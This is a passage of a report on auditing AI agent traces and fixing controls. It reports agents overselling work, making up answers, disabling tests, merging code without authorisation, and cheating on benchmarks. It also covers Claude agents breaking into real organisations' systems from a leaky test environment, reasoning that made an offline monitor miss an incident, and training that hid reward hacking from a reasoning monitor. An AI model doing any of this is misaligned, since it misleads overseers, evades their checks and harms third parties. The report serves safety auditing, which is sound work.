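The researchers found that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 traffic would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. The rate was 11 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, so a sample of 200,000 responses would contain about 20 to 70 cases. The researchers also knew about the behaviour before they ran the test, and a known behaviour is easier to recognise than a new one.

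The audit covered about 1.3 million real conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and all conversations with attached files. The audit therefore could not have found a new kind of mistake that a model made only when it read an attachment.

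The graders that measured each kind of misbehaviour labelled only the last response in a conversation. This suits chat better than agent work, where an error may depend on two actions many steps apart.

### The clean audit of GPT-5.4

Before looking at 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new class of misbehaviour would reach a rate of about 0.003%. Their audit found no new class.

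A class at exactly that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of this size. The researchers assumed that the audit would find any class with at least 10 cases, but they have tested the audit on only one new class, calculator hacking. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against new misbehaviour that is as easy to recognise as calculator hacking, and weaker evidence against anything subtler. It also can't rule out very rare disasters, such as a failure once in 10 million conversations.

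A simulation of GPT-5.4's traffic predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system, including a different process for generating responses. A sample of 200,000 simulated responses would have contained about three cases, compared with about 70 in the same number of real responses, so a discovery audit that used simulated traffic could have missed a class of error that was fairly common in real use.

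The method worked much better for some known classes. For GPT-5.4, it predicted that the model would misstate or invent tool results in 198 of every 100,000 responses. The real figure was 207, up from 65 for the previous model. Across all 20 categories, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. For categories whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts were closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

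Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data.

### Coding agents inside OpenAI

The same study also used about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, separate from the 1.3 million conversations. In these sessions, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls. The researchers used them to test whether they could simulate agent sessions realistically, not to search for new classes of error.

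The main difficulty in simulating agent work is that an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems during a test, so another model has to make up the tools' replies. An AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time when that second model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier tool replies and read-only access to network services, compared with 11.6% without these aids. A rate near 50% means the judge could hardly tell the two apart, so audits of simulated agent work may become practical.

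OpenAI also monitors real sessions by its coding agents. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor covers at least 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest comes mainly from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor reads each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigns a category and severity level to anything suspicious.

In its first five months, the monitor raised no alerts at the highest level on real work. It raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts across tens of millions of sessions, or at most about one per 10,000 sessions. The rate of misconduct may differ, because OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in everyday work. The highest level covers conduct such as coherent scheming, which a model might try to hide.

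The monitor flagged every case that employees reported and found others that would probably have gone unnoticed, so employee reports are an incomplete control. In one case, an agent that was refused access tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. It also found that its agents were generally too willing to work around restrictions to complete a task, but it reported no evidence that they had goals beyond the task.

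A few months later, OpenAI did report new kinds of failure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff observed failures that pre-release tests had missed, including sequences in which each action looked acceptable by itself. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions or a rate, so this is evidence that close observation can reveal new failures, but not of how often it does.

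### Coding agents in public projects

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, examines about 8,600 sessions. Some come from Transluce's own coding work, and the rest come from a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, described in *SWE-chat* (2026). The collection contains only logs that developers chose to publish, so it over-represents early adopters and leaves out private company code.

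Transluce's researchers first read individual sessions, looking for ways in which agents create a false impression of success. They chose two behaviours to measure:

- Overselling: the agent describes its work as more complete, certain or thoroughly checked than the evidence supports.
- Monitor evasion: the agent weakens a test, review or other form of oversight without the user's permission.

They then developed a rubric for each behaviour:

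1. Claude Fable turned a short description and some annotated examples into detailed instructions, which the researchers reviewed and partly rewrote.
2. The researchers ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, checked some of the severe cases and compared the results with a small set of human labels.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every case that the rubric rated severe. It wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the rating.
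4. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

Claude Opus 5 applied the finished rubrics. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code directly into a live product.

| Severe behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

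In one severe case, an agent used a tool to ask the user 16 questions about a project. The tool was broken and returned an empty answer each time, with a message saying that the user had answered. The agent made up all the decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. No error message appeared, and the problem was discovered when the user asked where the answers had come from.

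In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. The researchers classed this as overselling, but not severe overselling, because the agent had good reason to expect the link to be there and the user could check at a glance.

These definitions help explain why Transluce's 1.8% is so much lower than the 37% of work reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim. Yang and colleagues also counted minor claims, and they calculated a percentage of reports rather than sessions. Transluce designed its checks mainly to remove false alarms from the severe cases. GPT-5.6 Sol could overturn a severe rating but did not review sessions without one, so Transluce's figures may be too low.

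Both behaviours were already known, but the audit shows how common they were outside staged tests and that ordinary controls had not prevented them. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it, or switched off tests. Reviews and tests are weak controls when an agent has enough access to skip them.

The gap between the public sessions and Transluce's own is too large to be due to chance, but the audit can't show what caused it. The two groups of people may have given their agents different tasks, instructions or supervision. The models can't be compared fairly either, because each handled different sessions, which weren't assigned at random. If developers gave their hardest jobs to the newest model, for example, it would have had more opportunities to exaggerate its success.

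Tang and colleagues combined 5,785 sessions from the same public collection with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents. The 20,574 sessions cover 1,639 projects and make up a set more than twice as large as Transluce's. But they counted only problems that developers objected to, while Transluce's method can also find errors that the developers missed, if those errors fit one of the two rubrics.

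### Cheating in old test runs

An organisation can also audit traces it collected for another purpose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests models on sets of tasks called benchmarks. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on CAISI's search of old test runs for cheating, which they define as solving a task in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure.

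CAISI had too many traces for people to read, so it used three language models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each reviewer received the trace, the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, including an "other" category. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

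| Benchmark | Intended task | How agents cheated | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve a hacking challenge to find a secret string | Looked up the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
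| CVE-Bench, internal version | Attack a server through a specified flaw | Overloaded the server instead | 4.8% |

All four figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. The first three also rest on very few runs. CAISI found four cases on Cybench and two on SWE-bench Verified. It also found five cases on SWE-bench Verified of disabled checks or code written to suit the tests, all by o4-mini.

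The 4.8% rate depends on the design of the tasks as much as on the behaviour of the agents. The internal CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found loopholes in the same few. Other tasks could have produced a much higher or lower rate. The figures are also a poor guide to how often current agents cheat, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and CAISI tested different models on different benchmarks.

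In each of these cases, the automatic grader was the control that failed. It worked as designed but checked only the result, such as whether the server had stopped responding. These were coverage gaps for the tests' operators, although other researchers had already described similar cheating.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't help them because the benchmark restores the original tests before grading. These attempts don't show up in the final scores, but a reader of the traces can see them and see that the control stopped them.

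CAISI's work also suggests a way to find unfamiliar errors. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the team sometimes asked the reviewers, while developing them, to flag any successful solution that differed from the expected one. This produces many false alarms, because a different solution may be valid, but nobody has to predict how an agent might cheat. The invoice company could similarly flag every session that departed from its normal payment procedure, even if the payment was correct.

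The investigation also revealed mistakes by the testers. CAISI learned from other organisations' published traces that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. It also discovered that a Cybench configuration file had accidentally contained a solution, which agents had found.

### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Anthropic searched its traces in July 2026 because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had done anything similar during cybersecurity tests, so the search was closer to an incident investigation than to a discovery audit.

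The search grew in three stages:

1. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day of starting, it had found three incidents in six runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
2. In August, while gathering traces for an outside review by METR, staff noticed a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.
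3. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million traces from tests, training and other work. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million traces to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

In each incident, Claude had to find a secret string on a fictional company's computer. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and the connection was open. Claude then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion.

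The fourth incident shows how much the sampling frame matters. It wasn't among the original 141,006 runs, so reading them more carefully could not have found it. The larger scan could also miss incidents, because its initial scan would have dropped any trace with no visible sign of internet access before Claude could review it. Finding the four incidents again is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the scan.

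A small random sample would probably have missed all six runs. Reviewers who read 3,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 12% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally used automatic reviews of only a sample of traces after the tests.

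### How a second reading changed the diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems were part of a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's account.

The new diagnosis came partly from experiments on the trace of a run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers showed individual tool outputs from the run to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only three places, or about 1% of its actions.

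The researchers also edited the trace to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged more often that the systems might be real, but behaved in much the same way. It abandoned its original route only after an unambiguous statement that a machine was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It had described milder forms of both before, so it did not consider them new kinds of failure. But it had no warning of such severe cases from its pre-release tests, none of which had combined a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the environment was real.

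Anthropic also replayed the traces of the three July incidents through controls it uses elsewhere. One was the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks individual actions. Another was part of its offline monitoring, in which a model reads traces afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Would the offline monitor have flagged the incident? |
|---|---|---|
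| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not, as it flagged only about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes, as it flagged about half of the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only user messages, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. Removing the reasoning from every trace would not be a good general solution, because the monitor needed it to detect the harm in the research model's run. An auditor could run a scanner on each trace with and without the reasoning, then examine the cases where the results differ.

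Anthropic had known about biased reasoning before the incidents but had not been tracking it closely. Once it focused on the problem, it used a classifier to look for milder examples in training, and found them in between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In the most common form for Mythos 5, the model broke an instruction after reasoning that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed it.

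### New classes and known ones

All five main audits counted something people already knew how to describe, but only the ChatGPT audit also found a clearly new class of error.

| Traces | New class found? | Known errors counted | Control that had failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations | One in retrospect, and none with GPT-5.4 | 19 kinds of misbehaviour, besides calculator hacking | OpenAI had no category for calculator hacking |
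| Tens of millions of coding sessions by OpenAI staff | None reported | About 1,000 moderate alerts | Employees had not reported some of the cases |
| 8,600 coding sessions | No | Two behaviours, each severe in about 2% of public sessions | Agents could bypass reviews and tests |
| CAISI's old test runs | New loopholes, but familiar kinds of cheating | Successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of runs | Graders checked only results |
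| 481 million Anthropic traces | No, but more severe cases of known faults | Four incidents | The test environment was open to the internet |

These audits don't show that new classes of error are rare. Apart from the ChatGPT audit, they were mainly searches for conduct that somebody had already described, so they were unlikely to find anything else. Even the ChatGPT audit looked for misbehaviour by the model, which might not include an honest mistake such as paying an invoice twice.

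The count of new classes also depends on how broadly people define them. OpenAI already had a category for models that misstate what their tools returned or invent results. If its researchers had put calculator hacking there, the table would contain no new class. Anthropic's "recklessness" is broad enough to cover many mistakes that would need different controls.

Asking which control could have stopped the error is more useful. Calculator hacking was a coverage gap because OpenAI had nothing designed to detect it, whereas Anthropic's break-ins were misses because a properly sealed test environment would have prevented them.

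## How do findings become changes to the controls?

When a reviewer finds two payments for one invoice, the quickest response is to recover the money and tell the agent not to pay twice, but this deals only with that invoice. To deal with all errors of this kind, the company has to confirm the error, find out how widespread it is and what causes it, and test any control it adds.

### Confirming the error

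The company should check the trace against evidence from outside the agent's system. If the bank statement shows two payments and the supplier made one delivery, the error is real. If the bank never made the first payment, the agent's retry did no harm this time but was still unsafe. The company should also save a copy of the trace before the normal retention period ends.

Reviewers can wrongly dismiss a finding as well as wrongly accept one. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Anthropic was creating training environments for Claude faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, reviewed them and found problems in more than 10%. It also learned that human reviewers had dismissed some real problems as false positives. The invoice company should have a second person recheck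 some of the dismissed findings.

Until a permanent control is ready, the company can hold any second payment on the same invoice until a person approves it.

### Searching for further cases

Once the company can describe the error, a simple program can search every stored trace for it. If the company keeps traces for 26 weeks and the rate has been steady, a search for two payments with the same invoice number would find about 260 double payments. The company then has a list of payments to recover and a much better estimate of how often the error happens than the sample gave.

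That search would miss duplicate emails and supplier records. To find those, the company should search for their cause, a failed call that the agent repeated without a check in between. The Error Discovery tool that Husain describes can automate this search.

Nuclear power stations have developed this search further. US regulations require them to find and correct problems promptly. If a problem is significant, the operator must also determine its cause and act to prevent a repeat. Staff report problems through a corrective action programme, which can receive thousands of reports a year at one station. After a serious problem, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission check that the operator has carried out two reviews:

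- An extent-of-condition review asks where else the same problem exists.
- An extent-of-cause review asks where else the causes of the problem have had an effect.

Suppose a pump fails because a technician used the wrong grease. In an extent-of-condition review, the operator checks the other pumps for the wrong grease. If the technician was following a work instruction that nobody had compared with the manufacturer's manual, the extent-of-cause review is a search for other unchecked instructions, including ones unrelated to pumps.

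For the invoice company, checking extent of condition means looking for other ways the agent could pay twice, such as duplicate refunds or a second payment in a later session. Extent of cause depends on why the agent retried. If its software reports every time-out as a failure, the company should check every tool that uses this software, including those with no known duplicates.

A corrective action programme works only if people look for the causes of the problems they find. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear station in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid and rust had been clogging the filters of radiation monitors for years, and staff had kept replacing the filters without tracing the source.

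### Ranking by harm and frequency

An audit usually produces more findings than a company can repair at once. A rough way to rank them is to multiply how often each error happens by how much it costs. Here are some invented figures for the invoice agent:

| Error | Cases a week | Average cost per case | Expected cost a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double payment | 10 | $300 | $3,000 |
| Duplicate payment notice | 30 | $2 | $60 |
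| Bank details sent to a stranger | 0.02 (one a year) | $100,000 | $2,000 |

The figure for bank details is very uncertain. If it comes from a single case in a year, the true rate could be more than five times as high, which would put this error at the top of the list. The calculation also treats one loss of $100,000 as equal to 333 losses of $300, although the company might recover from the small losses much more easily. It makes sense to move an error up the list if its harm is large and irreversible.

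### Finding the cause

Wu divides the cause of each failure into a trigger that starts it, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it. All three are present in the double payment:

| Part of the cause | In the invoice example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The bank replies too slowly | Wait longer for a reply |
| Amplifier | The software reports "payment failed" whenever it gets no reply, so the agent tries again | Report "result unknown", and make repeated payments harmless |
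| Concealer | Each control examines one payment at a time | Compare all payments with the bank statement every day |

Waiting longer would prevent some double payments, but a lost connection would still cause others. Wu calls a repair cosmetic if it deals only with the trigger, because new triggers will always arise outside the system, whereas the system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers. Every recurrence in Wu's records followed such a repair.

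The company should test its explanation before building a control around it. It can replay time-outs in a test environment, changing only the message from "payment failed" to "result unknown". Suppose the agent retries without checking after a quarter of time-outs. Even if the new message made no difference, the agent would avoid this error in all of five replays about 24% of the time, so five successes are only weak evidence that the old message caused the error. It would avoid the error in all of twenty replays only about 0.3% of the time.

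In Wu's case of a 60-day backup failure, investigators ruled out six explanations over several weeks. One repair corrected a real fault in file ownership, but the backups kept failing because of macOS's privacy restrictions. AI coding tools can make it more common to repair a fault that isn't the cause, because they suggest plausible repairs quickly. Another of Wu's cases involved five successive "fixes" for a problem that copying one file would have solved.

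### Choosing the control

Seven kinds of change are possible, and several could reduce double payments:

| Change | In the invoice example | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | The agent prepares payments but cannot send them | The agent rarely needs the access, or could do severe harm with it | It also prevents useful work |
| Add a fixed rule | The bank ignores a payment whose reference it has already processed | Software can recognise the error exactly | It misses variants that the rule doesn't describe |
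| Add an approval step | A person approves any payment that follows a time-out | Cases are few and need judgment | People may approve without checking |
| Add a scanner | A program or model searches finished sessions for double payments | The company can still undo the harm | It acts after the error and may raise false alarms |
| Add a test | Engineers simulate a time-out before each release | Engineers can reproduce the error | It covers only the situations they thought of |
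| Change the instructions | The agent is told to check the account before paying again | The old instructions were wrong or unclear | The agent may not follow them |
| Retrain the model | The model practises handling time-outs | The same bad habit appears in many tasks | It is expensive and can have hidden side effects |

The fixed rule is the best control for the double payment, because the bank can recognise a repeated reference without understanding the invoice. The company's software should create the reference before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. If the model created the references, it might use a new one for each retry, and the bank would accept both payments. The company should also correct the misleading error message, which could cause other mistakes.

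The company still needs to compare bills with past deliveries to catch payments made for both an invoice and its reminder.

Removing a permission works well when the agent has no legitimate use for it. After the assistant in Wu's study silenced itself by writing to a reserved file, Wu blocked its file tools from writing there. The choice is harder when the agent needs the same access for proper work. After finding that agents had looked up answers, CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline. But in its cybersecurity tests, agents also used the internet for legitimate work such as installing software, so CAISI allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

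CAISI found that some of its own instructions had contributed to the problem. It hadn't told agents not to look up solutions to Cybench's hacking challenges. On CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a specified flaw, CAISI had banned all outside information, even though it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. The new rules allow the source code but forbid published analyses of the flaw. CAISI also recommends enforcing such rules by discarding runs that break them or having a language model mark those runs as failures.

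Instructions often reduce an error without eliminating it. Wu explicitly instructed the assistant's language models not to invent facts and to label the strength of their evidence. In one job, the kinds of unsupported claim that Wu targeted fell by between 53% and 92%. Wu treats such instructions as the last layer of defence, after measures that keep error messages and unlabelled material away from the model.

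### From one repair to an automatic check

A repair protects only the place where someone makes it, so Wu describes three stages in turning a failure into lasting protection:

1. **Single repair.** An engineer fixes the fault where it appeared. The invoice company adds a unique reference to its payment tool.
2. **General rule.** The team writes down a rule for every similar case. For example, any tool that changes something outside the system must make repeated calls harmless.
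3. **Automatic check.** A program enforces the rule across the whole system. Whenever an engineer adds or changes a tool, the program tests whether a repeated call has a second effect.

Wu's team had written 23 general rules and built 14 automatic checks by June 2026. A single repair may not stop an error from recurring. For example, engineers fixed a script that used a code module without loading it, but two days later an automatic editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight scripts. A safeguard in each script ignored the error and let the work continue, so all eight skipped a new validation step while the tests passed.

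Every recorded recurrence involved a lesson that had led only to a single repair. Lessons that had become written rules or automatic checks had no recorded recurrences. This supports going beyond the single repair, but it doesn't show that automatic checks work better than written rules. The study lasted eight weeks, so some checks had little time to fail. Automatic checks are still a sensible precaution, because a written rule depends on every engineer and AI coding tool following it.

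### The danger of training on what an audit finds

Retraining can change a model's behaviour in situations that no outside control covers. It can also teach the model to avoid whatever the audit detects while the underlying problem remains.

Google saw this when a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

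| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who searched the reasoning for mentions of hacks would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

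Google uses what its monitors find to repair its models' training environments, but avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal, according to the report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Similarly, the invoice company can repair its payment tool without penalising the model for writing "the payment failed, trying again", since those words help auditors find unsafe retries.

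Training on the model's actions can also produce a misleading improvement. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail someone to reach its goal. They compared several kinds of training:

- About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%.
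- Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.
- Conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma achieved the same improvement as that larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automatic audits. The model trained on the advice conversations did better in such an audit, although those conversations were much less like the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on material too similar to a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

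They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards. An unsafe retry after a time-out could be narrow enough. To check, the company should leave some tools out of the training examples and test the retrained agent on them. If the agent handles payments correctly but still sends duplicate emails, it has not learned to retry safely in general.

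Rewarding good behaviour can go wrong in a similar way. Xataka reports that during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model learned to add many warnings and caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave higher scores to responses that contained them. Anthropic returned to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment.

Another approach is to train a model to report its shortcuts. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, trained a model to say when a hint had influenced its answer. They then trained it on tasks that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of its responses followed such a hint without saying so, compared with 88% without the earlier training. The method made the shortcuts easier to detect but was not designed to prevent them, and hints in a prompt are a much simpler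 case than a long agent session.

### Proving that the control fires

To test the new control, the invoice company should cause the error deliberately in a safe setting. It can build a simulated bank that makes a payment but withholds its reply, then let the agent retry:

1. With the control switched off, the simulated account should show two payments. If it shows one, the test hasn't reproduced the error.
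2. With the control switched on, the account should show one payment.
3. The company should repeat the test with variations, such as a lost connection, a restart of the agent or a retry in a new session the next morning.

Without such tests, 67 governance checks in Wu's system ran empty code for months. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but their code was in a field with a different name. Nobody noticed until someone deliberately broke the system to test a new check and the check still passed.

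Deliberate faults also exposed checks that searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code. Elsewhere in the system, a summary counted checks that failed but not those that crashed, so it reported that every rule held when some checks weren't working. A crashed control should count as a failure until someone has investigated it.

Wu later staged 16 failures. Ten repeated known incidents and six tested suspected blind spots. The controls caught all 16, but only after Wu had added checks for weaknesses that the exercise revealed. The result is therefore evidence that the added checks worked on these failures, but little evidence of how the controls would handle others.

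The test environment should match the live system closely. One of Wu's repairs worked on the development machine but failed twice in a day on the live one, which used a different operating system.

### Measuring false alarms on clean traces

A control can stop every double payment and still do too much harm if it blocks legitimate payments. Suppose 30 sessions a week correctly pay an invoice in instalments. A rule that refused every second payment on an invoice would stop 10 double payments and 30 correct ones. If the reference includes the instalment number, the bank can tell instalments from double payments.

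The company can estimate the false positive rate by running the rule over stored traces that reviewers have confirmed as clean. If the rule would have blocked none of 3,000 random traces, the 95% upper bound is about 0.1%, which still allows 10 wrongly blocked sessions a week. The company should also test unusual but legitimate cases, such as payments in instalments and a payment reissued after the supplier returned the first one. CAISI recommends storing the labels from human reviews so that testers can reuse them whenever a control changes.

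Stored traces can't show how the agent would respond when a new control blocks it. It might look for another way to pay. A new control should therefore start by raising alerts without blocking anything, then block payments in a small share of sessions while people watch the results. Wu used a similar sequence for a tool that corrects the system's settings. It first only raised alerts, then showed what it would change, and made changes only after a week without discrepancies.

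Repairs can also break other parts of a system. One of Wu's repairs for a silent failure changed how a shared retry program reported errors, and twenty scripts that used it began stopping partway through without warning. After adding the control, the invoice company should rerun its ordinary tests, including those for tasks that seem unrelated to payments.

CAISI found that clearer rules can reduce false alarms without any change to the scanner. When it rewrote its instructions to state more clearly what agents were allowed to do, the language models that reviewed the traces flagged fewer legitimate actions.

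### Checking whether the error returns

After the company adds the unique reference, it should keep searching every session for double payments. If they continued at the old rate of 10 a week, only about one week in 22,000 would have none. A random sample of 500 sessions would be a much weaker test, because most such samples would have missed the double payments even before the repair.

The company should also count unsafe retries. If the agent still repeats 50 payments a week without checking, the references are preventing double payments but the agent's behavior hasn't changed. A new payment provider that ignored the references would bring the double payments back.

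Random sampling still matters because the next error may take a different form. In Wu's study, new silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate while the number of defences grew.

### Retiring controls

Every control takes time or money and can fail in its own way. Wu therefore adopted a "Sunset Law", under which the team tries to retire an equivalent mechanism before adding a new one. The team also tries to store each piece of information in only one place, so that copies can't become inconsistent. Wu reports that incidents became less frequent over the next five weeks, but acknowledges that other changes may explain this. New silent failures also kept appearing steadily, which is another reason for caution about how much the policy helped.

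To decide whether to keep a control, the company should ask how many errors only that control would catch. Suppose a scanner for double payments wrongly flags 200 sessions a week and each takes five minutes to check, which adds up to about 17 hours of work. Once the bank ignores payment requests that repeat a reference, the scanner might have almost nothing left to find. The daily comparison with the bank statement takes less work and catches more kinds of error, so it is a better control to keep.

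A lack of alerts isn't enough reason to remove a control, since a rarely needed safeguard may prevent a disaster. The company can plant an error to see whether the control works and whether another control would catch the same error. If another control catches it, the company can stop the original from blocking actions but let it record alerts for a few more weeks. Any real error that only the original control flags during that time is a reason to keep it.

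## What do aviation and medicine show about sampling ordinary work?

Airlines and hospitals used to learn about errors mainly from accidents and staff reports. Both found that reports cover a small and unrepresentative share of errors, so they began to sample ordinary flights and hospital stays. In these audits, as in a discovery audit of agents, auditors examine work that nobody has complained about.

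ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the UN's civil aviation agency, explains why reports miss so much. Pilots often describe only the outward event, such as flying at the wrong altitude, and may be mistaken about its cause. They also develop shortcuts around clumsy procedures. Once everyone uses a shortcut, it seems normal and nobody reports it, which ICAO calls the "normalization of deviance". Staff at the invoice company could likewise get used to correcting one of the agent's mistakes by hand and stop mentioning it.

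Griffin and Resar (2009) write in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* that hospital staff report only 10–20% of errors, and that 90–95% of the reported errors cause no harm. A hospital that relied on reports would therefore learn mostly about harmless errors.

### How a Line Operations Safety Audit works

In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers sit in the cockpit on scheduled flights. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s. It works as follows:

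1. **Agree on the terms.** Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations to discipline pilots.
2. **Choose and train observers.** Most are pilots from the same airline. At some airlines, management and the association each write a list of candidates, and only people on both lists can take part.
3. **Observe.** The observer asks the crew's permission, then watches without interfering unless the flight is in serious danger. If the crew refuses, the observer asks another crew.
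4. **Write and code.** The observer writes an account of each phase of the flight and codes the threats and errors, without recording names, dates or flight numbers.
5. **Check the data.** Representatives of the airline and its pilots compare the coded errors with the airline's procedures and correct mistakes.
6. **Set targets.** Analysts look for patterns and turn them into targets, such as fewer checklist errors. The airline tells its pilots what the audit found and what it plans to change.
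7. **Repeat.** The airline makes its changes and holds another audit, usually two or three years later.

A threat is something outside the crew's control that makes the flight harder, such as a storm or a fuel-loading mistake by ground staff. An error is something the crew does, or fails to do, that departs from what they or the airline intended. Observers also record whether the crew noticed each error, how they responded and what happened next. An error can lead to an "undesired aircraft state", such as flying too fast on the approach to landing.

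Observers record successes too. An airline can learn from how a crew noticed and corrected a wrong setting, even though the flight ended normally. Auditors of the invoice agent could compare sessions where it checked the account after a time-out with sessions where it paid again without checking.

### What observers saw on ordinary flights

*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports results from 4,532 flights in 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. About 80% of the flights contained at least one error, and the average was three. Crews failed to notice or respond to about 45% of the errors. Most errors had no consequences, but about a quarter led to another error or an undesired aircraft state. About a third of all flights had at least one such state.

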